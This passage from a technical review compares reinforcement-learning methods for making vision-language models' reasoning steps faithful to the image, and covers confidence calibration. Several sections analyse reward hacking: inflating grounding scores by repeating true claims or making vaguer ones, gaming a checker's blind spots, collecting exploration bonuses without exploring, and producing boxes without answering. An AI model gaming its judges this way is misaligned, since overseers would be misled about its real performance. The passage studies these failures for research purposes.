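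The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 64.2% when it answered directly, without writing any reasoning. Ordinary GRPO averaged one point higher than that, and Faithful GRPO three points higher. On three of the seven benchmarks, the original model's direct answers were more accurate than Faithful GRPO's.

The grounding result is larger. Qwen3-VL-30B scored the traces during training and GPT-5.4 scored them afterwards, so the model can't simply have learned the quirks of one judge. But at 86.0% grounding, many steps are still false. If errors were independent, a trace with five visual claims would be entirely true 47% of the time, up from 20% with ordinary GRPO. Errors probably cluster in difficult images, which would raise both figures. On MindCube, grounding rose from 37.3% to 60.1%, so about two in five visual claims were still false.

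### Scoring the whole trace at once

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PaLMR*, use a judge that never sees the image. Gemini 2.5 Flash first describes each training image in at least 150 words, listing objects, attributes and relationships, without knowing the question. The untrained model also writes a reference response. During training, a text-only judge reads the description and decides whether each new rollout is better than the reference response, paying particular attention to conflicts with the description. The reward is

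$$R = S_{\text{visual}}\,(0.9\,S_{\text{answer}}+0.1\,S_{\text{format}}),$$

where $S_{\text{visual}}$ is 1 if the rollout wins the comparison and 0 if it loses. A rollout that loses earns nothing, even if its answer is right.

They chose comparisons because scores for single traces were reliable only when the trace was essentially correct. With comparisons, the best judge agreed with people more than 88% of the time on 100 responses to geometry problems. But geometry is a narrow test, and the judge may do worse on crowded photographs, where a description is more likely to leave something out.

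A trace can win a comparison and still contain false statements. Trace A could win if the reference response contained more errors, and it would then receive the full reward despite its imaginary shelf. The judge's instructions also mention helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail, so a trace could win for reasons other than accuracy.

PaLMR raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on HallusionBench from 63.8% to 70.9%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 66.7%. On MathVista, PaLMR scored slightly below ordinary GRPO, at 73.8% against 74.1%. The strict pass-or-fail rule made little difference. PaLMR averaged 61.9% across four benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for a version that instead added a bonus for right answers that won the comparison, and about 61% for ordinary GRPO.

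The advantage mostly disappeared with a newer model. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.2% on HallusionBench with PaLMR and 75.3% with ordinary GRPO. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reference responses, which came from the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If a stronger model's responses beat these references in nearly every comparison, $S_{\text{visual}}$ is almost always 1 and the reward reduces to the ordinary one. Generating new references from the model being trained might fix this, but the standard would then change as the model changed.

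A rubric breaks the judgement into several criteria. *Genesis* (2026) scores each response on three of them:

- **Logical validity:** whether each step follows from the ones before it.
- **Completeness:** how much of a reference trace the response covers.
- **Process consistency:** whether neighbouring steps contradict each other or argue in a circle.

The method combines a weighted average of the scores with the answer and format rewards, and gives the answer reward the most weight. Like Faithful GRPO, it then assigns the same advantage to every token in the rollout.

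The judge, Qwen3-32B, receives the response, the question and the correct answer, but the image is not among its listed inputs. Information about the image enters the reward mainly through the reference trace, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote after seeing the image and the answer. If a response covers three of four reference steps perfectly and omits the fourth, its completeness score is 0.75. Adding a false claim about something the reference doesn't mention would leave that score unchanged.

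The trained models, also called Genesis, improved greatly on some benchmarks, but little of the improvement came from the rubric. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 66.5% on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, compared with 47.9% for the original Qwen3-VL-32B. A version trained on the same data with a reward for answers alone scored 66.4%. The rubric's largest benefit was on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, where it raised accuracy from 66.2% to 68.5%.

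The researchers also built UNREAL, a benchmark of 600 questions about images that contradict common sense, so that relying on a language prior leads to the wrong answer. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 25.7% on it, against 24.3% for the original model. The difference is about eight questions, so the training did little to overcome the language prior.

### Sending credit to particular words

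Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, target the specific words that are false. They trained a checking model, Perceval, to take an image, a question and a response and copy out every phrase that misdescribes the image. They trained it on responses from Qwen2.5-VL in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked the errors.

GRPO first gives the whole rollout its usual advantage $A$. The method then lowers the advantage of the tokens in phrases that Perceval copied out:

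$$A' = A-\alpha\,|A|.$$

All other tokens keep $A$. The strength $\alpha$ is 0.1, so a false claim in a rollout with an advantage of +1.22 gets +1.10. Training still reinforces the claim, only 10% less than the rest of the response.

A small penalty can still matter over many rollouts. It always discourages false claims, so it determines the net effect of training on those that ordinary GRPO would not consistently encourage or discourage.

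*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides credit more sharply, but for text-only models. Its questions require combining facts from several documents, and the dataset identifies the facts each question needs. A verifier checks whether each sentence of the trace uses those facts. In a rollout with a positive advantage, supported sentences get full credit and unsupported ones get none. If the advantage is negative, only the unsupported sentences are penalised, and they get the full penalty.

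The table applies each rule to the advantages from the earlier example, in which two of five rollouts counted the cups correctly.

| | True claim, right answer | False claim, right answer | True claim, wrong answer | False claim, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | +1.22 | +1.22 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Perceval | +1.22 | +1.10 | −0.82 | −0.90 |
| FaithRL's rule | +1.22 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 |

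Under FaithRL's rule, a lucky guess no longer reinforces "one on the shelf", and an accurate description of the cups is no longer penalised because the model miscounted them afterwards. This fixes the credit problem in ordinary GRPO, provided the verifier is right.

Perceval did worse with a stronger penalty. On V*, a test of finding small objects in large images, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 80.1% with no penalty, 83.3% with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 78.5% with $\alpha = 0.3$. Min and colleagues suggest that the strong penalty also falls on harmless words inside the marked phrases, such as articles and prepositions. Gui and colleagues, however, got their best results when they withheld credit from unsupported sentences completely. A strict rule may be safer in their method because checking a sentence against a short list of known facts is easier than checking it against a photograph,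 so the checker would make fewer mistakes. The two methods differ in many other ways, though.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, Perceval raised accuracy on V* from 84.3% with ordinary GRPO to 86.4%. V* has only 191 images, so the gain is about four questions. Accuracy on MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose by three points, although the method applied the penalty only to perception questions in training. Accuracy on ChartQA, a chart-reading test, fell slightly.

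Perceval can also help after training. It finds the first false phrase in a response, the system cuts the response off just before that phrase, and the model continues from there. With up to 16 attempts, this raised the smaller model's accuracy on V* to 89.5%, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote among 16 responses.

### Which methods improved the steps?

Many of these results are for answers, which can improve without better steps. The methods compare as follows.

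| Method | What it checks | How credit reaches a step | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful GRPO | Consistency, visual sentences, boxes | Through one advantage for the whole rollout | Accuracy, consistency, grounding |
| PaLMR | The response against a reference, using a description of the image | Through one pass or fail for the whole rollout | Accuracy |
| Perceval | Claims about the image | Through a lower advantage for false phrases | Accuracy, Perceval's own error counts |
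| Genesis | Logic, coverage of a reference trace, consistency | Through one score for the whole rollout | Accuracy |
| FaithRL (text only) | Sentences against known facts | Through full or no credit for each sentence | Accuracy, hallucination, supported sentences |

Faithful GRPO has the best evidence on images because a different judge scored its steps. PaLMR's higher score on HallusionBench is encouraging, but that benchmark checks answers rather than reasoning steps.

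Min and colleagues tracked the share of responses in which Perceval found an error. It fell early in training and then levelled off. They argue that a continuing fall would have indicated reward hacking, and that the plateau therefore shows the improvement was genuine. But a model that had learned a few phrasings that Perceval misses could produce the same curve. Scoring the same responses with an independent judge would distinguish the two explanations.

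FaithRL, which rewards individual steps, offers the clearest contrast with ordinary training. The share of supported sentences in its traces rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training. With ordinary GRPO, which rewards answers, the share stayed about flat even though answers improved a great deal. At least on these text questions, the steps became better supported only when they were rewarded directly.

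### Judge errors and easy claims

Faithful GRPO raises its multipliers when the model misses a threshold, so a judge's mistakes can raise them even when the model is right. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects one true sentence in ten. A model that described every image perfectly would score 0.90, and the multiplier would rise by 0.0025 after every batch. Over 1,000 batches it would grow from 1 to 3.5, pushing the model to avoid true sentences that the judge rejects.

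Kancheti and colleagues refer to a check of their grounding judge against human annotations, but the appendix they cite covers only the scoring of final answers. Perceval has a related weakness, because it and the model it corrects both start from Qwen2.5-VL and may misread the same images in the same way.

A model can also raise its grounding score by making easier claims, such as "there are several cups" instead of "there are three cups", or by leaving out doubtful details. The sentence reward in Faithful GRPO doesn't penalise either choice as long as the answer is right. But the box reward penalises missing boxes, and the completeness score in *Genesis* penalises missing steps.

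A model could also raise its grounding score by repeating true claims. A trace with one true claim and one false one scores 50%. Repeating the true claim eight more times would raise that to 90% if each repeat counted. The judge's instructions are unclear on whether repeats count. They tell the judge to accept a sentence that restates a correct observation, but also to skip sentences that add nothing new. In one published trace from the trained model, four of the five sentences make the same true claim, that the picture shows three giraffes.

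The share of supported steps can mislead, as the results for FaithRL show. Gui and colleagues also tested their model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and checked each step against the official solutions. The share of supported steps was 67.5% for ordinary GRPO and 74.1% for FaithRL. Yet the number of supported steps fell from 3,867 to 3,584, because the model wrote fewer steps overall. The share rose because unsupported steps fell proportionally more, from 1,861 to 1,254. This looks more like useful pruning than gaming the measure, since accuracy rose from 72.3% to 86.9%. But readers need the counts to tell the two apart, and Kancheti and colleagues report only the share of correct visual sentences.

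### The cost of checking

Judges add computing time. PaLMR took 546 seconds per training step, 37.5% more than the 397 seconds for ordinary GRPO. When its judge gave a verdict without reasoning first, almost all the extra time was eliminated, but the judge's agreement with people fell to about 60% and there was no longer a gain on MMMU, another test of university-level questions. FaithRL used 13.7% more GPU hours than ordinary GRPO. It saved time by processing the documents once and reusing the result for every sentence.

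Checking each visual sentence against the image requires many decisions. Faithful GRPO samples five rollouts for each of 128 questions in a batch. If two thirds of the answers are right and each trace has five visual sentences, the grounding judge must make more than 2,000 decisions per batch. Rewards that need no judge avoid this work.

### Do accuracy and fidelity rise together?

Kancheti and colleagues conclude that faithful reasoning and accurate answers are complementary. Their results show that one method can improve both, but not that better steps caused the better answers. The extra rewards also let the model learn from groups in which every answer is right, and that signal could raise accuracy by itself. The grounding reward may also improve perception generally, which would help the answers even if the model made no use of the written steps.

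Like Faithful GRPO, Jia and colleagues' ranking of correct responses improved both accuracy and consistency. But the results depend on how the rewards are combined, and multiplying them worked poorly.

FaithRL shows how the answer reward can change the outcome. Some of its questions have no answer in the documents, and the model should decline to answer those. The reward for a right answer equals the model's initial hallucination rate, and the penalty for a hallucinated one equals its initial rate of correct answers. A model that starts with 59.2% correct and 16.3% hallucinated answers would gain 0.163 for a right answer and lose 0.592 for a hallucinated one. Declining to answer a question that does have an answer earns 0, so guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only if the guess has more than about a 78% chance of being right.

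When Gui and colleagues added step-level credit to the ordinary reward, the average share of correct responses fell from 82.8% to 77.8%. When they added it to the new reward, the share rose from 79.8% to 82.4%. This combination, their full method, produced about as many correct responses as ordinary GRPO and about half as many hallucinated ones (7.3% compared with 14.4%). But it was less accurate on answerable questions. On MuSiQue, the dataset they trained on, its accuracy on those questions was 54.2%, compared with 65.9% for ordinary GRPO, because the model declined to answer more often.

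Closer agreement between trace and answer can also make a model easier to mislead, as Zhao and colleagues found with false hints. Faithful GRPO's grounding reward might prevent this by penalising the model for repeating a false hint in its trace. Its published results come from questions without planted hints, so they do not test this.

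## Can training reward attention to the image directly?

Some methods reward things a program can compute, such as how much a response depends on the image, where the model's attention goes, or whether a bounding box in the reasoning trace marks the right object. This avoids the cost and errors of having a judge read each step. Other methods change the traces the model learns from.

### Comparing intact and damaged images

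If a description comes from the image, hiding most of the image should make that description less likely. mDPO's image term already used this idea for preference pairs. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, add it to GRPO. Their method, PAPO, blacks out about 60% of the image at random. It then compares the probability of the model's own response $y$ with the intact image $v$ and with the masked image $v^-$:

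$$s=\frac{\pi(y\mid v,q)}{\pi(y\mid v^-,q)},\qquad J_{\mathrm{PAPO}}=J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\gamma\,(s-\log s-1)-\eta_1 H_{v}-\eta_2 H_{v^-}.$$

The term in brackets estimates a KL divergence. It is zero if masking doesn't change the response's probability, and 0.31 if masking halves it ($s = 2$). Its weight $\gamma$ is only 0.01 or 0.02. $H_v$ and $H_{v^-}$ are the entropies of the model's predictions with each image, and penalising them keeps training stable.

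The table shows average accuracy over eight benchmarks, one of which also counts a second time for its most visual questions.

| Base model and baseline | Baseline (%) | With PAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO without KL penalty | 50.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO without KL penalty | 61.3 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |
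| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO with entropy penalty | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 |

PAPO's largest gain, a relative 17.5% according to the paper's abstract, is over a DAPO run that collapsed late in training. PAPO gains less than one point over a DAPO run with an entropy penalty, which delayed the collapse. For the 7B model, dropping GRPO's KL penalty is enough to get almost all of PAPO's gain over ordinary GRPO. More than half of that gain comes from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%.

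Wang and colleagues also hand-sorted 200 wrong answers from the 3B model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to perception errors. PAPO reduced perception errors by 30.5%. These error counts are more direct evidence about perception than accuracy is, but they leave out false descriptions that precede a right answer.

### Sensitivity is different from accuracy

A false statement can depend on the image as much as a true one. Suppose a dark line behind one of the three cups looks like the edge of a shelf, and the model writes "one on the shelf". Masking the line makes that phrase less likely, so PAPO rewards the model for writing it. This bonus doesn't depend on the rollout's advantage, so it also applies when the final answer is wrong.

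The model can also increase the bonus without getting better at reading intact images. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.9 with the intact image and 0.45 with the masked one. If training lowers the masked probability to 0.045, $s$ rises from 2 to 20 and the bracketed term rises from 0.31 to 16. GRPO's own KL estimate uses the inverse ratio, which would give about 2 instead of 16, but neither version has an upper limit.

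This over-optimisation happened in practice. With $\gamma = 0.02$ and no entropy penalty, the 7B model began to write words unrelated to the question. With $\gamma = 0.04$, the 3B model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%, and the entropy penalties could not prevent the collapse. Blacking out the whole image made collapse happen sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that doing so encourages the model to attend to the image regardless of its content.

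MIRL, the method that Zhang and colleagues compared with the DAPO baseline described earlier, puts a cap on the reward. The model writes a description of the image before it reasons. For a description of $k$ tokens, the score is

$$\mathrm{MI}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid v,q,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid q,y_{<t})}.$$

This estimates mutual information, here meaning how much the image helps to predict the description. MIRL treats negative scores as 0 and scores above 0.5 as 0.5, then rescales them to run from 0 to 1. A description gets the maximum score once its tokens are typically about 1.65 times as likely with the image as without it, and a higher ratio does not increase the reward.

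MIRL samples ten descriptions for each question, keeps the six with the highest scores and generates two full responses from each. It also trains the description tokens with a reward that gives 90% of the weight to the answer and 10% to the score.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MIRL averaged 70.2% accuracy on six benchmarks. DAPO averaged 69.2% with the same number of full responses and 69.8% with 16. MIRL's accuracy fell to 68.7% when descriptions were chosen at random and to 68.0% when the lowest-scoring ones were chosen. Rewarding the description tokens only for their score raised that score fastest, but accuracy was 68.8%.

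Zhang and colleagues found that higher-scoring descriptions more often led to right answers, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.94 across the benchmarks. But they calculated these correlations from averages over groups of responses, so the score of a single description may be a much weaker predictor of a right answer. In one example, a description that gives an angle as 35 degrees scores 0.42, while a vague sentence about triangles scores 0.08. They did not measure whether the descriptions were true, and one that misread the angle as 53 degrees could score just as high.

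Other methods use sensitivity to the image to decide which tokens to train on. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* found that only a small fraction of the tokens in a trace depend strongly on the image. Its method, VPPO, updates the model only on those tokens and gives more weight to rollouts that depend more on the image overall. Sensitivity to the image can also help indicate how confident a model should be.

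### Training attention in two stages

A model can misread the image, or it can read the image correctly and then fail to use what it read. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) treats these as separate problems. In one example, a model correctly reads an angle as 55° but calculates with 125° instead.

The first stage, anchoring, is supervised training on 6,000 examples. Gemini 3 Flash draws boxes around the parts of each image needed to verify the answer, and the prompt includes a special "focus" token. If $a$ is the share of that token's attention that falls inside the boxes, the added loss is

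$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{focus}}=-0.8\log a-0.2\log(1-a).$$

This loss is lowest when $a$ is 0.8, so the focus token learns to direct most of its attention to the relevant regions before the model starts reasoning.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on 13,200 questions. The method masks the boxed regions and finds the response tokens whose predictions change most. It then compares the average attention these tokens give to the image with the average for the remaining tokens. If the first average is more than twice the second and the answer is right, the response gets an extra reward.

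The ratio can rise even when the model attends to the image less overall. If the image-dependent tokens give the image 10% of their attention and the others give it 6%, the ratio is 1.7 and the model gets no reward. If the others drop to 4% while the image-dependent tokens stay at 10%, the ratio rises to 2.5 and the model gets the reward. Even so, this reward helped more than the one for total attention that Tian and colleagues tried.

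The table shows what each part added for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 47.9 |
| Ordinary supervised training, then GRPO | 48.6 |
| Anchoring, then GRPO | 49.2 |
| Anchoring, then GRPO with the attention reward | 51.3 |

The attention reward contributed most, mainly on mathematics. It raised accuracy on HallusionBench only from 69.6% to 69.8%. With the 3B model, the full method scored 43.9% and GRPO scored 39.6%.

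Giving the attention reward too much weight can make a model less robust. Robustness here is the share of problems the model solves in all ten visual variants, divided by its average accuracy. The 3B model's robustness was 36.1% with no attention reward and peaked at 37.7% with a weight of 0.1, but it fell below 36.1% with a weight of 1.

*Faithful-MR1* also assessed the reasoning steps in 788 responses to geometry and other mathematics problems whose details appear only in the image. Gemini 3 Flash listed the visual facts needed for each problem, then checked which ones the response stated correctly and which of those the written derivation used. All figures in the table are percentages, and the third column is the product of the first two.

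| Model | Needed facts stated | Share of stated facts used | Needed facts stated and used | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2 | 63.3 | 41.3 | 26.5 |
| Vision-SR1-7B | 74.6 | 49.4 | 36.9 | 41.8 |
| VPPO | 65.1 | 62.9 | 40.9 | 41.9 |
| Faithful-MR1 | 61.3 | 66.7 | 40.9 | 45.1 |

The paper's figures give weak support for its conclusion that accuracy depends more on using facts than on stating them. The untrained model uses a larger share of the facts it states than VPPO or Vision-SR1 does, but answers far fewer questions correctly. Faithful-MR1 uses a larger share still, but it states fewer facts, so the share of needed facts that it both states and uses is about the same as before training. The rise in accuracy must therefore have come largely from something else, such as better calculation.

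The judge also had the correct answer, which could make it more likely to accept that a successful derivation used a fact. It checked only for the listed facts, so other false claims in a trace would not affect these scores. The test assesses the written derivation and doesn't establish causal faithfulness.

### Steps that point at the image

Attention is internal to the model, but the model's written output can also refer to specific locations in the image. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (Sarch, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes ViGoRL, a trained model that attaches a pair of image coordinates to each reasoning step.

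Its warm start uses about 30,000 traces from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. A tree search tries several continuations of each partial trace and concentrates on those that lead to right answers. Some traces include a false start and a correction. GRPO then rewards right answers and valid coordinates, but nothing checks whether the coordinates match the sentence.

On SAT-2, a spatial reasoning benchmark, ViGoRL-3B scored 62.9%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary GRPO. Most of that difference came from the warm start, since a version with the same kind of warm start but no coordinates scored 58.7%. On BLINK, which tests several visual skills, the three versions scored 48.5%, 46.5% and 45.4%. On RoboSpatial, ordinary GRPO scored slightly higher than ViGoRL-3B, with 69.7% against 67.1%.

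Another version of ViGoRL can zoom. When the model gives a coordinate, the system returns an enlarged crop centred on it. The crop can restore details lost when the full image was shrunk, which ordinary reasoning can't recover. On V*, the test of small objects in large images, the 7B model scored 78.0% before training and 86.4% with zoom. The 3B model scored 74.2% before training, 79.1% with coordinates alone and 81.2% with zoom.

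The training also gives a bonus of 0.2 for each new crop at least ten pixels from earlier ones, for up to four crops. Without this bonus, the 3B model scored 78.0%. But in an image 2,000 pixels wide, moving a crop ten pixels barely changes it, so a model could collect the bonus without exploring the image.

The training of TreeVGR, from *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025), rewards the model for producing bounding boxes that cover the true ones and for avoiding unnecessary boxes. In the main ablation of this 7B model, the box rewards raised accuracy from 38.0% to 50.4% and average box overlap from 27.2% to 44.0%. On two other tests, they raised accuracy by about three points. One of the simpler versions listed boxes to increase its coverage score and never gave an answer.

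A correct box shows that the model located an object, but the sentence beside it can still be false. Trace A in the three-cups example could include a correct box around every cup and still describe one as sitting on a shelf that isn't in the image. A correct box also doesn't show whether later steps use the object. Kancheti and colleagues found that the trace contradicted the answer in 16.2% of ViGoRL's responses and 26.0% of TreeVGR's.

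Locations make a trace easier for people to check. In a small study by Sarch and colleagues, participants judged 72.8% of ViGoRL's points to be accurate. They rated accurate points 3.8 out of 5 for helping them understand the step, and inaccurate ones 2.3. A radiologist could check a claimed fracture faster if the model marked it on the scan, but a mark in the wrong place could mislead the radiologist or waste their time.

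### Selecting the traces a model learns from

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already sometimes writes, so some researchers try to give the model better traces to start from. In *Be Faithful When Response*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026) select traces for a warm start by testing whether the steps matter. They take traces with right answers, remove one step at a time and have the model answer again. They keep a trace only if at least one removal makes the answer wrong. A judge model must also give the trace full marks for visual grounding, causality, consistency and overall faithfulness.

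This is the only method in the section that uses a causal test to choose its training data. The test is lenient because one influential step is enough to pass, even if the others have no effect. That step could be the last one, which directly supports the chosen answer.

The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-VL-2B on five benchmarks.

| Warm start | Before reinforcement learning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
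|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| 20,000 traces | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| 40,000 traces | 78.6 | 79.2 |
| 60,000 traces | 78.9 | 79.4 |

Nearly all the improvement came from supervised training, and adding more traces didn't help. The training questions came from the same benchmarks as the tests, so the model may have learned their style and format. Gao and colleagues don't compare their selected traces with unfiltered ones, so we can't tell how much the causal test contributed. Their analysis of faithfulness consists of reward curves from reinforcement learning, which don't measure whether the steps are true.

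Lu and colleagues instead add better traces during reinforcement learning itself. In their trajectory-guided training, one of the eight rollouts for each question comes from a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and the other seven come from the 7B model in training. The larger model's trace counts only if its answer is right. If the other seven rollouts are all wrong, a correct trace from the larger model still provides a training signal, because its advantage is +2.65 and that of each wrong rollout is −0.38.

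The method gives more weight to expert tokens to which the smaller model assigns an unexpectedly low probability. It also multiplies each token's weight by the smaller model's probability divided by the expert's, to correct for the text having come from the expert. These two adjustments partly cancel out. If the smaller model gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the expert gives it 0.8, the second adjustment reduces its weight by a factor of 16.

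With 2,100 geometry problems, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 57.2% with GRPO to 58.5%, and from 56.9% with DAPO to 59.5%. Expert traces did not help without the first adjustment, as GRPO then scored 57.0%. Lu and colleagues chose the strength of that adjustment by comparing scores on the same five benchmarks. For DAPO, the best setting was 14, while 15 scored only 57.9%, so part of the reported gain may be luck. They did not score the reasoning steps.

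### Measured fidelity and inferred fidelity

The table separates what researchers measured in the reasoning steps from what they inferred from accuracy. The accuracy figures come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the methods.

| Method | Base model | Accuracy without and with the method (%) | Direct measure of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8, 61.7 | Perception errors behind wrong answers (3B model) |
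| Faithful-MR1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.9, 51.3 | Needed facts stated and used |
| ViGoRL | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.0, 62.9 | Human ratings of points |
| TreeVGR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.0, 50.4 | Overlap with true boxes |
| MIRL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.2, 70.2 | None |
| Faithful warm start | Qwen3-VL-2B | 71.1, 79.5 | None after training |
| Trajectory-guided GRPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2, 58.5 | None |

TreeVGR's boxes clearly improved, but its reward included box overlap. ViGoRL's ratings have no baseline from before training. PAPO's error counts are the best sign that a method of this kind reduced misreadings, although they cover only responses with wrong answers. None of the seven methods has a published count of all the false visual claims in its traces before and after training, though Kancheti and colleagues' grounding score approximates one for Faithful GRPO.

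## Does reinforcement learning make a model's stated confidence reliable?

A radiologist could work around an unreliable model if its doubtful answers came with a warning. Many models will state a confidence with each answer, such as "8 out of 10", if the prompt asks for one. The number is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Ordinary verifiable-reward training does not reward calibration and tends to leave the model overconfident. Training for calibration works much better, but the resulting confidence depends surprisingly little on the written reasoning steps.

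### Two ways to score confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m)-\mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence on five and gets four right, and it states 60% on the other five and gets two right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

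AUROC measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the same model stated 60% for all ten answers, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC 0.5, no better than chance. In practice, the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B has an ECE of 0.025 but an AUROC of 0.517 on CLEVR's simple rendered objects. It is right 92% of the time and evidently states about that much confidence whether or not it is right.

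A model can be less accurate when it states higher confidence. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 but only 29% of the time at level 7, which it chose far more often.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages overconfidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one does not depend on the model's stated confidence. Declining to answer also earns 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than declining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six other datasets. The last row of the table shows their own method, RLCR.

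| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward apparently learned to state near-100% confidence in every answer. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, and the trained model's ECE matched its error rate on both HotpotQA (37%) and the other datasets (46%). Its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because it got more answers right.

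*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns about this weakness of ECE and adds a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. After the text-only Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO, its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and this overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

They argue that the reward itself causes the problem, because a policy can maximise it by putting all its probability on one correct response. However, a policy that spreads its probability over many correct responses earns just as much, so the reward allows extreme certainty but doesn't require it. Training does seem to push models towards it, and answer entropy also fell in the Apple experiments on vision-language models.

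Vision-language models are overconfident after this training too. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, measured ECEs of 0.33 to 0.36 in three models trained with ordinary GRPO. They report no scores from before training, so these figures don't show how much of the error GRPO caused.

### A reward for honest doubt

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) asks the model for a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 and subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts:

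$$R = a-(q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. For a model that is right 60% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

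The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence equals $p$, its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence lack that second property. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, a model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence earns −0.07 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

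RLCR lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA to 0.03, while accuracy fell by about one point. On unfamiliar datasets ECE was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing that analysis.

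Researchers disagree about whether improving calibration reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues prove that the best possible policy under their reward has no such trade-off. Ma and colleagues prove that when a model is overconfident, the update that most improves accuracy and the update that most improves calibration point in opposing directions. These results are compatible because the first concerns the policy that training should end with, while the second concerns the updates made during training.

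Ma and colleagues therefore reward the reasoning tokens for accuracy and the confidence tokens for calibration. They also use the group's success rate as a target for confidence. If three of five rollouts are right, the target is 0.6, which is less noisy than a 1 or a 0 for each rollout. On five mathematics benchmarks, their method matched GRPO's accuracy and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. It lowered expected calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

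### Separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

A wrong answer about an image may come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning, and a single confidence score can't indicate which. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, have the model describe the image, reason from the description, and give a score from 0 to 10 for each part. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these become the visual confidence $c_v$ and the reasoning confidence $c_r$. The method combines them with a harmonic mean:

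$$\Phi=\frac{2c_vc_r}{c_v+c_r}.$$

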